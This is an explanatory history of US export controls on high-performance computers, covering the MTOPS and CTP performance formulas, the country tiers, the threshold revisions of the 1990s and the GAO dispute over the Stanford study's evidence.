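# Revising export-control performance thresholds for computers, from MTOPS to AI chips

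## How a performance threshold controls computer exports

Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. The United States has applied them since the 1940s to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and has restricted fast computers for about as long. Computers are hard to control because a bank and a weapons laboratory may want the same model. Governments therefore chose a speed, called the control threshold, and require an export licence only for computers that exceed it. Officials have had to change the threshold many times since the early 1990s because processors keep improving. Since 2022 the United States has used the same method for AI chips, and some newer laws set a comparable limit on the computation used to train an AI model.

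In export law, a high-performance computer (HPC) is any machine above the current threshold, so the category changes whenever the threshold does. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress, reports that the Commerce Department set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) in 1992. It also reports that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the 1992 threshold.

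### Following one sale

Under the rules that took effect in March 2002, an American manufacturer with a customer in China first had to rate its machine. Chip makers calculated a figure for each processor and computer companies calculated one for each system, according to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. They didn't have to run a test program, because they used a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which combines the calculated speeds of all the processing elements in a machine.

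The manufacturer then compares the rating with the threshold for the destination country. The United States sorted countries into tiers by security concern, and China was in Tier 3, the strictest tier short of a near-total ban. As McLoughlin and Fergusson describe the 2002 rules, a computer rated up to 12,000 MTOPS needed no licence, and this covered ordinary desktops. Between 12,000 and 190,000 MTOPS, the seller could use a licence exception, a standing permission to export a controlled item without an individual licence if the sale meets stated conditions. The seller certifies on the export documents that the sale qualifies and does not have to apply. Above 190,000 MTOPS, the seller had to apply for a licence and wait for a decision.

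When a customer upgrades a computer, officials judge the final configuration, so the exporter has to declare the combined performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that runs the system, gives an example in its *General Policy and Processing Guidance for High Performance Computer Licenses*. A customer has a 69,000 MTOPS machine and wants to add 140,000 MTOPS. Either part alone would have qualified for the exception, but the total of 209,000 needs a licence.

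The application had to name anyone who would use the computer remotely and say how much access they would have. For most Tier 3 buyers, the Bureau also wanted a security safeguard plan signed by the customer, and for Chinese buyers, a certificate from China's trade ministry. The safeguards could include round-the-clock surveillance, audits of the computer's use, and limits on who could enter the room. The seller had to file a report by the end of the month after shipping.

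An exporter needs a licence for even a slow computer if it knows the machine will serve a nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's current rules also bar sellers from using the licence exception for computers to supply those programmes, or to ship parts that they know the buyer will use to push a machine past the permitted performance level.

Sellers can no longer use the middle route for China. Commerce renamed the exception when it replaced the CTP formula with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). The exception now covers all computers going to Tier 1, which includes most of the world, and none going to Tier 3. A seller therefore needs a licence to export any computer above the threshold to a Chinese customer.

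### Why governments wanted a limit, and why they chose a number

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Commerce and Defense Departments, explains the reasoning most clearly. It argues that the policy depends on three premises. There must be important military problems that only fast computers can solve well, some countries of concern must have the scientific and military capacity to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make control practical. The policy is unjustified if either of the first two premises is false, and unworkable if the third is.

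Nuclear weapons were the traditional reason for controlling computer exports, but McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. They add that a useful simulation of a nuclear explosion relies on data from real tests, which few countries have. A country that has this data gains a good deal from faster computers, because it can refine its weapons with fewer tests, or none, and so hide its progress.

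In codebreaking, the value of a result depends on how soon it arrives. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a cipher key that is worth having within 24 hours and worth less, or nothing, afterwards. In weapons engineering, speed is more a matter of convenience and quality. An aircraft designer who gets results overnight can try more variations than one who waits longer, and ends up with a better aircraft.

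These uses require very different computing speeds. McLoughlin and Fergusson reproduce estimates from the Stanford research that range from 4,000–6,000 MTOPS for designing a strike aircraft, through roughly 10,000–21,000 for simulating a nuclear blast, to more than 120,000 for processing signals from certain towed sensor arrays. In the late 1990s, the Commerce office that is now the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that the national security agencies had found "no definitive line" between militarily useful computing power and the rest. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) adds that, except for nuclear weapons, the executive branch had not determined how particular countries of concern might use these computers, or at what performance levels.

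Governments can also control exports by listing specific models. From 1984 to 1991 the United States and Japan, then the main makers of supercomputers, coordinated exports of about ten named machines. Goodman and colleagues report that the terms were unpublished and that manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary. Governments also have to add to a list every time a company launches a product. With a published formula and limit, a company can work out whether a new machine exceeds the limit before selling it.

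Governments care about how an exported computer is used, but use is hard to check, so they wanted an initial test that did not depend on trusting the customer. Officials and industry representatives told GAO that even remote monitoring could not show which applications a computer was running, and that it would require the buyer's cooperation. China allowed no American checks after delivery until 1998. Licensing decisions still consider use, as the safeguard plans show.

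Regulators used a calculated number instead of measured speed because measured speed depends on software. Commerce's industry advisers looked at Linpack, a standard speed test, and found that changing the operating system would change the score, which is a problem if the exporter does not know what the customer will install. Some company representatives also expected designers to find ways around any particular test. The CTP formula avoided these problems because it was based only on hardware, and its designers meant it to be simple and to fit many kinds of machine. However, it was less accurate than measurement, and it gave officials little control over buyers who linked many small computers together.

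### Who decides

Congress has the constitutional power to regulate foreign commerce and has delegated much of the work by statute. Commerce writes the regulations and issues the licences. Defense, State and Energy review both individual applications and proposed changes to the threshold. The National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the President, takes part in reviews of the threshold. In 1995 it chaired the working group that ordered the study to which Goodman and colleagues contributed. The President announced the results of threshold reviews in the 1990s, and GAO counted five revisions between 1993 and August 2000. A 1997 law also requires the President to justify increases for sensitive destinations in a report to Congress. Industry has formal input through the technical committees that advise Commerce.

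*Part 750* of the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations sets the timetable for processing individual licence applications. The Bureau has nine days for initial processing, which includes sending the file to the other departments. They then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and a department that does not answer in time is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a more senior committee, then to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. The whole process is limited to 90 days, but some steps, such as checking a buyer abroad, do not count towards the limit. For a company selling an ordinary server, this possible delay is a large part of the burden of being above the threshold.

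A limit in one country does little if customers can buy the same machine from another, so the United States has always tried to set limits jointly. From 1949 the main forum was CoCom, a Western committee in Paris that kept a common list of restricted goods for the Soviet bloc. Its members could block one another's exports. CoCom ended in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 as a looser body. Members agree on control lists by consensus and apply them through their own laws. No member can overturn another's licensing decision, and one country can make a sale that another has refused. Wassenaar has 42 members and revises its lists every year. The common threshold for computers comes from those lists, while the country tiers and licence exceptions are American additions.

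### Why a fixed number goes stale

Suppose the speed of mass-market computers doubles every 18 months, and officials set the threshold at eight times the speed of an ordinary machine. Eight is three doublings, so ordinary machines reach the limit after 3 × 18 = 54 months. In general, a threshold at *k* times the ordinary speed lasts 18 × log₂ *k* months. Doubling the margin from eight times to sixteen therefore adds only 18 months.

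Real growth is less steady than in the example, and the margin depends heavily on what counts as an ordinary machine. In August 2000 the President raised the level for Tier 3 countries to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO put the fastest mass-market chip at the time at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so the new limit was about eight times the speed of one chip, as in the example. But a chip of 6,100 MTOPS was due that autumn, which would cut the ratio to under five. Businesses also buy servers with several chips, and the administration chose 28,000 because it expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available in early 2001. The limit was about 8 per cent above that machine's speed, or roughly two months of growth at the assumed pace.

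The revision lag is the time between a change in technology and the matching change in the legal threshold, and part of it is procedural. In December 2021 the Wassenaar members agreed to raise the computer threshold from 29 to 70 weighted teraflops, the unit of the newer APP formula, because large servers were getting close to the old limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) records that Commerce sent the required report to Congress on 13 January 2023 and that the new level took effect on 14 March 2023, after a 60-day waiting period. American exporters therefore waited fifteen months to use an increase that the members had meant to cover a few years' growth.

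The rest of the lag comes before any formal step, while nobody is reviewing the threshold. Goodman and colleagues found that the government tended to put off reviews until industry had built up "a great deal of contentious pressure". They recommended reviewing the threshold at least once a year.

If officials raise the threshold too late, they burden ordinary trade. In the early 1990s, the rules began to treat workstation makers as supercomputer companies, which subjected them to costly safeguards. Controlling machines this common adds little security, since determined buyers can get them through other channels, and Goodman and colleagues thought that trying to do so would damage the credibility of the whole system. If officials raise the threshold too early, they release machines that still matter for security and could still have been controlled. Lowering the threshold later does not bring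 back the computers already sold.

Raising the threshold too late does harm that is easier to see than the harm from raising it too early, because companies know which orders they have lost and complain. The harm from an early increase would show up in foreign weapons programmes, if anywhere, and the evidence on those was thin. A 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study, quoted by GAO, asked the US security community which countries could use fast computers for which military purposes and "received few answers". Seeing little harm after an increase is therefore weak evidence that it came at the right time.

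There may also be no right time to revise the threshold. Goodman and colleagues observe that the computing power needed for a given military problem tends to fall over the years as algorithms and software improve, while the power of computers on open sale rises. Once the computers on open sale are powerful enough to solve the problem, any threshold high enough to allow ordinary trade also allows their export. McLoughlin and Fergusson cite a much-repeated account that the designers of the F-22 fighter used a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By August 2000, the fastest mass-market chip had three to four times that rating.

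## Up to 1995: the first numerical limits and the CTP formula

The United States controlled supercomputer exports for several years before it set a numerical performance threshold for them. The American company Cray Research released its first supercomputers in the mid-1970s, and American firms built almost all supercomputers until Japan learned to make them in the early 1980s. After that, a customer refused by the United States could buy from a Japanese company, so in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson call this the first multilateral attempt to control supercomputers explicitly for non-proliferation, to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction. CoCom already controlled sales to the Soviet bloc, and the new agreement extended control to non-communist buyers. The two governments amended the agreement in 1986, 1990 and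 1994.

*U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998) describes the American side of the arrangement as informal. Manufacturers negotiated individual sales with an interagency group under the Commerce Department. Japan set up a similar system, which American companies accused it of enforcing loosely. Johnston judges that the controls worked until the mid to late 1980s, largely because the machines were big, few existed, and they needed the manufacturer's help for years after delivery. This made it hard for a buyer to get one secretly and keep it running.

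Then other kinds of computer began to reach similar speeds, and their makers lobbied for a definition of a supercomputer. They hoped it would stop the Defense Department from interfering when allied countries resold ordinary American mainframes to the Eastern bloc. Congress put a definition into a trade act in 1988, with a limit of 160 megaflops. A megaflop is a million floating-point operations per second. Scientific work needs floating-point arithmetic because it handles very large and very small numbers. In 1990 Commerce replaced the single figure with limits of 100, 150 and 300 megaflops for different groups of countries, depending on the proliferation risk.

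Both sides of the later debate cited Cray's attempt to sell a supercomputer to India. Cray applied in 1990, and the sale collapsed in 1993 after years of review. By then India had built its own machine and was marketing it against Cray's. An official of the US Chamber of Commerce called this "a horror story". Johnston reports that supporters of strict controls argued that the delay had slowed Indian weapons work. They also argued that no foreign rival had taken Cray's sale, since India would not have built its own machine if another country had been willing to sell one. That is a fair answer to the complaint about lost business, but it does not address the new competitor that the refusal had helped to create.

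### CoCom's earlier measure

For computers in general, CoCom countries used a measure called the Processing Data Rate (PDR), expressed in millions of bits per second. Lawrence (1989), in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"*, a study for Commerce by the US standards institute, traces its definitions back 15 to 20 years. Hong Kong, then a British territory, wrote the same definitions into its *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988), which give the formula in full. PDR was the higher of two rates, one for fixed-point arithmetic, which is essentially arithmetic on whole numbers, and one for floating-point. The fixed-point rate was:

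(0.85 × bits in an addition instruction + 0.15 × bits in a multiplication instruction + 0.55 × bits in an operand) ÷ (0.85 × addition time + 0.15 × multiplication time)

The formula assumes a workload of 85 per cent additions and 15 per cent multiplications, and divides the bits handled by the time taken. For a processor with 32-bit instructions and 16-bit operands (the numbers an instruction works on) that adds in 0.1 microseconds and multiplies in 0.5, the bits handled come to 32 + 8.8 = 40.8 and the time to 0.16 microseconds, so the rate is 255 million bits per second. The floating-point rate used the same method with a mix of 85 per cent fixed-point additions, 9 per cent floating-point additions and 6 per cent floating-point multiplications.

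PDR was a poor measure of machines with several processors. If the processors shared memory, the fastest counted in full and each of the others at 0.75 of its rate. If each had its own memory, the exporter rated them separately and did not add up the rates. Lawrence shows the result with the 1987 limits for China, which allowed either 155 million bits per second with 72 million bits of memory, or 100 million bits per second with 134.5 million bits of memory. In her example, China could buy a machine with sixteen linked processors, each rated at 88 million bits per second and each with 8 million bits of its own memory, because no single processor exceeded 100 million bits per second and the memory totaled 128 million bits. It could not buy a machine with only two of the same processors sharing 80 million bits of memory. That machine's rate was 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154 million bits per second,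 which was too high for the second option, and its memory was too large for the first.

The definitions also required exporters to use the shortest operands available, down to a minimum of 16 bits for fixed-point and 30 for floating-point. Scientific programs often need longer ones, so PDR could miss the capability that governments cared about. Lawrence found that the definition of execution time made no sense for some parallel designs, in which one control unit sends the same instruction to many processors. The Defense Department had drafted a handbook to settle disputes over how to calculate PDR, but the handbook's examples were inconsistent. Lawrence recommended rewriting the definitions.

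Governments had to keep raising the PDR limits, as they later did with MTOPS. According to an undated Tech Monitor report, the limit for China rose from 285 to 550 million bits per second, enough to release most Unix workstations for export, and the limit for the Eastern bloc rose from 48 to 78 million. The China increase probably came after 1987, since both China figures are well above the limits in Lawrence's example.

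### 1991: a new measure and the 195 MTOPS limit

In November 1990 President Bush called for better international controls on fast computers, and Commerce proposed CTP as the measure. In May 1991 *If You Like Pointless Exercises*, by the computer designer Gordon Bell, still described PDR as the current measure. On 7 June 1991 the White House announced the result of talks with Japan in MTOPS, the unit of CTP. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater* (1991) defined a supercomputer as any machine above 195 MTOPS. CoCom was making the same change. Johnston reports that at a meeting in May its members judged that computers available from outside CoCom reached at most 26 MTOPS. That review led to a new control list. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets* gives the list's starting date as 1 September, the most likely date for CoCom's switch from PDR to CTP.

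The 195 limit therefore began as an agreement with Japan in 1991, and McLoughlin and Fergusson date Commerce's own definition to 1992. The United States and Japan required strict safeguards for sales above the limit to countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, and agreed to consult each other before each of these exports. They also hoped to bring in the European countries whose companies were starting to build supercomputers.

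Bell, then chief scientist at the manufacturer Stardent Computer, disliked the new measure, CTP. He thought PDR was acceptable because it was close to the peak speed that manufacturers advertised and a test could confirm it. But he wrote that CTP had "no physical significance" and that no machine could ever deliver the speed it implied. He wanted Commerce to use one or two standard speed tests, chosen to suit the activity it was trying to control, and to ask suppliers for a "time-varying metric". This was an early version of what is now called an indexed threshold, which moves by a fixed rule without a new decision each time. Commerce kept both CTP and the fixed threshold.

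### How to calculate CTP

The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, set out the full method in its rule *Computers* (1994). The Wassenaar Arrangement kept the same three steps in its 1998 control list. The steps apply to each "computing element", typically an arithmetic unit inside a processor, and one chip may contain several.

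The first step is to calculate the effective rate, R. The manufacturer starts with the time *t*, in microseconds, that the element takes for one operation. For floating-point work, R is 1/*t* for addition or multiplication, whichever is higher. An element that performs a floating-point addition in 0.01 microseconds has an R of 100 million operations per second. For fixed-point work, R is normally 1/(3*t*) for addition. Many elements are pipelined, meaning they start one operation before finishing the last. For these, the manufacturer may use the rate with the pipeline full. R is thus a peak speed, which real programs seldom sustain.

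**Step 2: the word-length factor, L.** Operations on longer numbers do more work, so the formula gives them more weight. If WL is the length of the operand in bits, then:

L = 1/3 + WL/96

For 64-bit operations L is 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. For 32-bit operations it is 2/3, and for 16-bit operations 1/2. The theoretical performance of the element is then:

TP = R × L

The manufacturer repeats this calculation for every operand length that the element supports and keeps the highest result. For example, an element that can perform either 100 million 64-bit operations or 200 million 32-bit operations per second scores 100 MTOPS at 64 bits and 133 MTOPS at 32 bits, so its TP is 133 MTOPS.

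These two steps partly answer one of Bell's objections. He had warned that a device doing simple logic on 16-bit data could get the same rating as a computer doing 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. In the 1994 version, simple logic processors also get only a third of their raw rate, and the word-length factor halves that for 16-bit data. Such a device would need six times the raw rate of the 64-bit computer to get the same score.

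**Step 3: the sum.** If there is more than one element, the manufacturer ranks them from fastest to slowest and adds them up, with a discount on all but the first:

CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + C₃ × TP₃ + …

The discount accounts for the time processors lose when they work together. For elements that share memory, every C is 0.75, as in PDR. Four equal processors with one element each therefore score 1 + 3 × 0.75 = 3.25 times as much as one.

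Elements with separate memories, joined by data channels, get a lower coefficient as their number grows:

| Position of the element in the ranking | Coefficient C |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 × *k* |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 × *k* |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 × *k* |
| Above 256 | 0.30 × *k* |

The factor *k* is the total data rate of the channels reaching that element, in megabytes per second, divided by 20, up to a maximum of 1. It does not apply to elements 2 to 12 if each is above 50 MTOPS. If the connections are fast enough for *k* to be 1, a machine with 300 equal elements scores 143 times as much as one element.

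Suppose a manufacturer has sixteen processors, each with one element rated at 100 MTOPS. If they share memory, the machine scores 100 + 15 × 75 = 1,225 MTOPS. If each has its own memory and channels carrying 10 megabytes per second, *k* is 0.5. Under the exception, elements 2 to 12 still count 75 each, while the last four count 37.5 each, for a total of 1,075 MTOPS. If the same sixteen processors are in separate computers on an office network, each computer is still rated at 100 MTOPS, because the note excludes local and wide area networks and any other connection that software provides.

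CTP fixed the fault in Lawrence's example. It would count her sixteen linked processors together because specially designed hardware joins them. If each had one element and the channels were fast enough, they would score 12.25 times one processor, compared with 1.75 times for the pair that shared memory, so CTP would rank the two machines correctly. The exclusion for ordinary networks left a different gap, which became serious once buyers learned to link cheap computers into clusters. The Wassenaar list covered part of this gap by separately controlling equipment that linked computers at more than 80 megabytes per second.

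When Commerce replaced the formula in 2006, it conceded in the Federal Register that CTP was "difficult to calculate". One difficulty was deciding what counted as an element. If a unit could do an addition and a multiplication in the same clock cycle, the manufacturer had to treat it as two elements.

### Checking the formula against a real server

That rule explains a discrepancy in the published figures for Intel's Itanium, a processor for business servers. McLoughlin and Fergusson give 6,500 MTOPS for one chip and 190,000 for a server with 32 of them. The limit that took effect in 2002 was based on the server figure. If each chip counted as a single element, the server would score (1 + 31 × 0.75) × 6,500, or about 157,600, which is 17 per cent below the published figure.

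The industry's figures are more precise. The Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports' *U.S. Computer Industry Endorses New Export Control Proposal* (2000) rates one Itanium at 6,132 MTOPS and a server with four at 23,731. The server's rating is 3.87 times that of one chip, not 3.25. Each of the three added chips contributes about 5,866 MTOPS, nearly 96 per cent of the first chip's rating.

The discount on a second chip is so small because the formula applies it to each element rather than to each chip. If a chip has eight equal elements, each worth 1, the first chip scores 1 + 7 × 0.75 = 6.25, since seven of its elements are already discounted. A second chip adds 8 × 0.75 = 6, again 96 per cent of the first. Only the fastest element in the whole machine counts in full, so when chips have many elements, the first adds only slightly more to the score than each of the others.

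At the same 5,866 MTOPS for each extra chip, a server with 32 Itaniums comes to 6,132 + 31 × 5,866, or about 188,000 MTOPS, which agrees with GAO's 2002 finding that such servers "approach" 190,000. So 6,132 is the chip rating that fits the published totals. A rating of 6,500 with the same small discount would put the server at about 199,000, over the new limit. The 6,500 may have been rounded, or confused with the control level for single microprocessors, which the Bureau of Export Administration had raised from 3,500 to 6,500 MTOPS.

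The case also shows how much a server's CTP rating could depend on the internal design of its chips. Two 32-processor servers could have ratings that differed by a quarter even if their chips had the same rating, so an official who knew only the chip's rating could not tell which server would exceed a limit.

### From 195 to 1,500

Manufacturers welcomed the 195 MTOPS limit at first, but by 1993 it covered workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers used. Smaller computers needed no licence if they fell below a lower limit, which HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) put at 12.5 MTOPS. That was roughly the performance of an Intel 486 machine that a hobbyist could buy for about $1,000, and less than half of the 26 MTOPS that CoCom had found on sale outside its membership two years earlier.

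On 29 September 1993 the Clinton administration announced that it would raise the licence-free level to 194 MTOPS at once, propose a level of 500 MTOPS to CoCom, and raise the threshold that defined a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. The 194 level did not apply to exports to China, the former Eastern bloc or the countries that Washington treated as rogue states. HPC Select News reported that industry lobbyists had asked for exactly these licence-free and supercomputer levels during six weeks of meetings. An alliance of thirteen computer companies had brought a series of chief executives to Washington. Its lobbyist told officials that companies would ship tens of thousands of new machines late that year, and that Commerce would face a flood of licence applications if it did not act first. After the chairman of Silicon Graphics raised the matter with Clinton at a lunch, the President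 sent his aides a note telling them to be bolder.

The administration expected to free $24 billion of computer exports from licensing immediately, and perhaps another $6 billion after talks with allies. Opponents had less influence. Stephen Bryen, whom Johnston classes as a non-proliferation advocate, told a House committee that month that looser controls were a "prescription for proliferation". He wanted other governments to review each licence, to avoid repeating the sales that had helped Iraq's weapons programmes.

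The United States and Japan both applied a new supercomputer level of 1,500, although Washington had announced and wanted 2,000, and sources disagree about which figure was the threshold. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that the United States moved to 2,000 on its own, and that Japan protested and raised its controls only to 1,500. They also state that the two countries agreed on a threshold of 2,000, yet they give 1,500 as the American definition of 1994. The rule that Commerce published on 24 February 1994 resolves most of this. It raised the American definition from 195 to 1,500, which Commerce described as agreed with its partner in the supercomputer regime. Commerce added that the United States "continues to seek" 2,000. The Wisconsin Project's *Pentagon Urges Reduction in Controls on Supercomputers* dates the new definition to December 1993, about two months before the rule appeared.

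Johnston instead attributes the lower figure to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a US government body that lobbied hard against 2,000. Both accounts could be partly true, since Japan's resistance would have suited the agency. But Japan's objection fits the rule better, because if the US government had changed its own mind, it would have had no reason to keep asking for 2,000.

According to the 1994 rule, CoCom also raised the limit on its list to only 260 MTOPS, not the 500 Washington had proposed. American exporters could now ship computers up to that speed without an individual licence to nearly every destination, including China. For most friendly countries the limit rose from 195 to 1,000 MTOPS, or to 500 if the country was on a special list for nuclear proliferation. The limit for Iran and Syria stayed at 6. Exporters therefore faced different thresholds for different destinations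 two years before the United States organised these thresholds into tiers.

Commerce put the rule into force on the day it was published, without asking for public comments, because the law exempts military and foreign affairs matters from that step. It also cancelled the conditions on old licences for computers that no longer needed a licence under the new limits, so foreign customers could stop following the safeguards those licences required.

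The revision took 32 months, from the agreement on 195 to the rule on 1,500. In May 1994 a representative of Sun Microsystems, a workstation maker, told Congress that its products had an average life of only 18 months. The increase more than made up for the delay, since 1,500 is 7.7 times 195, which equals about 53 months of growth if speeds double every 18 months. Counting from June 1991, growth at that rate would have used up the increase by late 1995. Clinton announced the next round of increases in October 1995.

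## 1995 to 1998: the Stanford study, country tiers and the duty to report to Congress

The increases that Clinton announced in October 1995 drew heavily on the Stanford study by Goodman and colleagues. Earlier thresholds had come out of bargaining between agencies, companies and Japan. Goodman's team wanted a method that others could check and repeat, so they began by working out which thresholds anyone could justify. They had about three months, from late April to late July 1995, and much of the later argument was about what they had lacked the time or data to show.

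### How the study worked out a range

The bottom of the range was the speed of the fastest computer that governments could no longer keep from a determined buyer. The top was the speed needed for the least demanding important military use that required a faster computer than that.

If computers of 4,000 MTOPS can no longer be controlled, and three military uses need 1,000, 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS, export controls cannot prevent the first use. A threshold between 4,000 and 7,000 can still restrict the other two, while a threshold of 8,000 would not restrict the second. If every important use needed less than 4,000, no threshold would be useful.

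To find the lower bound for a threshold, Goodman and colleagues compared the best computers built in Russia, China and India with the best Western computers that sellers could not track. The Western machines were now faster. Workstation makers had begun to put many processors into one machine, and the performance of these systems had grown about a hundredfold in three years.

The Stanford study lists six features that make a computer hard to control. Small machines are easy to move, and old ones are often resold. If the owner can add processors without help, a slow machine can become a fast one after delivery. Machines sold in large numbers are hard to track, and companies' estimates of how many units they could keep track of ranged from about 200 to several thousand. Sales through dealers leave no single company with a full record of where the machines went. A low starting price widens the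 market, because many university and company departments could buy a computer costing less than about $500,000 on their own authority.

Silicon Graphics' PowerChallenge, for example, combined these features. In 1994 it cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen. A buyer could start with the small version, which fell below the threshold, and add processor boards later. Silicon Graphics and Cray were confident they knew where nearly all their machines of this kind were, but they could not know how many processors each one now contained.

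The Stanford study assumed that a computer model became uncontrollable about two years after its first sale, when newer models replaced it and a second-hand market developed. This made short forecasts fairly simple, because the computers that would be uncontrollable in 1997 were already on sale in 1995. The study put the bottom of the range at about 4,200 MTOPS in 1995 (4,000 to 5,000 in its summary), 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997, and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. It acknowledged that two years might be too long, since some workstation models made 70 to 90 per cent of their lifetime sales in that time. If the right period was one year, any threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS would already be going out of date in 1996.

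The top of the range was harder to find. The Defense Department had data on about 700 of its own computing applications, but most of it described the computers people used or wanted, not the slowest that would do the job. The researchers interviewed engineers to find that minimum, but had time to cover only a small fraction of the applications. The answers were partly subjective, because engineers seldom think about how slow a computer they could tolerate.

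Many of the research and design applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so export controls could no longer prevent them. Among the applications that controls could still prevent, one group of research uses began at about 7,000 MTOPS and a group of operational uses, such as battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, at about 10,000. The authors concluded that the traditional reasons for the controls, basic nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, no longer justified them.

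They then set out four options:

| Threshold (MTOPS) | What the authors expected |
|---|---|
| 4,200–5,000 | Would control everything still controllable, but would go out of date rapidly in 1996 and 1997 |
| 5,000–7,000 | Would give up very few uses not already lost at 4,000, and would last through 1996 |
| 7,000–10,000 | Would release computers for sonar development and radar processing, with little compelling reason to do so |
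| 10,000–15,000 | Would also release computers for military weather prediction, unmanned aircraft and simulation of nuclear blasts |

Their reasoning supported the second option, although companies would gain little from it at first. Companies had sold only a few dozen machines of about 7,000 MTOPS worldwide, at several million dollars each. The authors expected the price to fall below a million dollars within one to three years, which would greatly increase demand.

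### The four tiers of January 1996

Commerce published the new rule on 25 January 1996. It sorted the world into four country tiers:

| Tier | Destinations | When a sale needed a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 countries, including Japan and most of Western Europe | Never |
| 2 | 106 countries, including South Korea, South Africa, Poland and the countries of Latin America | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50 countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Vietnam and much of the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons programmes, above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
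| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Near-total ban |

According to GAO, officials assigned each country to a tier based on six criteria: its weapons programmes, its membership of international control regimes, the quality of its own export controls, its relations with the United States, any United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history.

In Tier 3, the need for a licence now depended on the buyer as well as the computer. A company could ship a 5,000 MTOPS server to a Chinese bank without a licence, but not to a Chinese missile factory. The company had to decide which kind of buyer it had, and record the buyer's name and address, any dealers involved and the intended use. It also had to report unlicensed sales to Commerce every quarter.

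Two of the new limits match figures in the study. The civilian limit of 7,000 MTOPS was the top of the second option, and the Tier 2 limit of 10,000 was where the operational military uses began. The limit of 2,000 for military buyers does not match the study and was less than half the speed that the study considered already beyond control. Officials could neither explain the figure to GAO nor produce a document that justified it. It may have been the same 2,000 that Washington had been seeking from Japan since 1993.

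A low limit for known military buyers is still defensible. The government may not want an American company to supply and service a weapons laboratory's computer, even if the laboratory could get a similar one through a dealer. But that argument applies to computers of any speed, so it doesn't explain why screening should start at 2,000 MTOPS.

### The dispute over the evidence

In September 1998 GAO published two reports on the rule, one requested by Senator Thad Cochran and the other required by law. Neither proposed different thresholds. Harold Johnson, who presented the findings, said at a hearing that the auditors had examined how officials reached their decision and whether they had enough information (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999).

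GAO found no empirical evidence in the Stanford study for its central claim, that computers below a certain speed were uncontrollable. The study argued that tracking these machines would cost more than government and industry could tolerate, but it did not estimate the cost. Its two-year period was also a judgement, introduced with the words "we feel". Government agencies told GAO they had no evidence that countries of concern had illegally upgraded American computers.

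The criticism of the study is fair, but the lack of known upgrades is weak evidence that none occurred. Over three years, American embassy officials had made only 20 on-site checks of exported computers, and special teams from Commerce had made another 19 visits in 1997. These checks established a computer's location and would rarely have caught an owner who had added processors.

GAO and Commerce also disagreed about what it meant for a computer to be available. American law defined foreign availability as supply from outside the United States that was large enough, good enough and free enough of restrictions to make American controls ineffective. By this test, computers above 2,000 MTOPS were not available to Tier 3 buyers. Only three Japanese companies competed with American ones worldwide, and two of them reported no sales to Tier 3, while one German company reported a few. American exporters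 could not name any Tier 3 sale they had lost to a foreign rival.

Tier 3 countries could not easily build their own machines either. The confirmed Chinese models reached about 2,500 MTOPS and the Indian ones about 2,000, and both used American technology. An Energy Department official believed Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

Commerce called this way of judging availability an outdated "Cold War concept" that made little sense in open world markets. It cared whether a buyer could get a computer from anywhere, including an American model from a foreign dealer. The Stanford study had made the same argument, so weak Japanese and German competition does not refute it. GAO found some support for this view. Foreign governments said they did not enforce American rules on the resale of computers exported without a licence, and the auditors could not establish whether buyers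 in Tier 1 had resold any improperly.

Commerce had weakened its own position, however, by telling Congress in March 1998 that the key to effective controls was to set them above the level of foreign availability. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency rejected that principle in its comments on GAO's findings. It argued that foreign availability was hard to determine and that the United States helped create it by exporting computers and parts.

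The administration had a weaker answer to the complaint that nobody had assessed the threat. Its instructions for the Stanford study had included assessing how countries of concern could use fast computers for military purposes. The study described only American uses, and explained that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. The Defense Department then made no threat assessment of its own because, a former senior official told GAO, nobody had asked it for one. Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had information on how fast computers could help foreign nuclear programmes, but according to Commerce, officials had not used it in their decision.

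Defense replied that it had considered the risks in 1995 and that the Stanford study was only one of many sources. The auditors reviewed the four sources that officials identified and found that the Stanford study was the only one officials had consistently cited in support of the change. Commerce argued that computing power was secondary for many military uses and that computers were not a "choke point" for military production. When asked for its research, Commerce could cite only the same study. Defense's own list of critical military technologies, meanwhile, described high-performance computing as an enabling technology for modern warfare.

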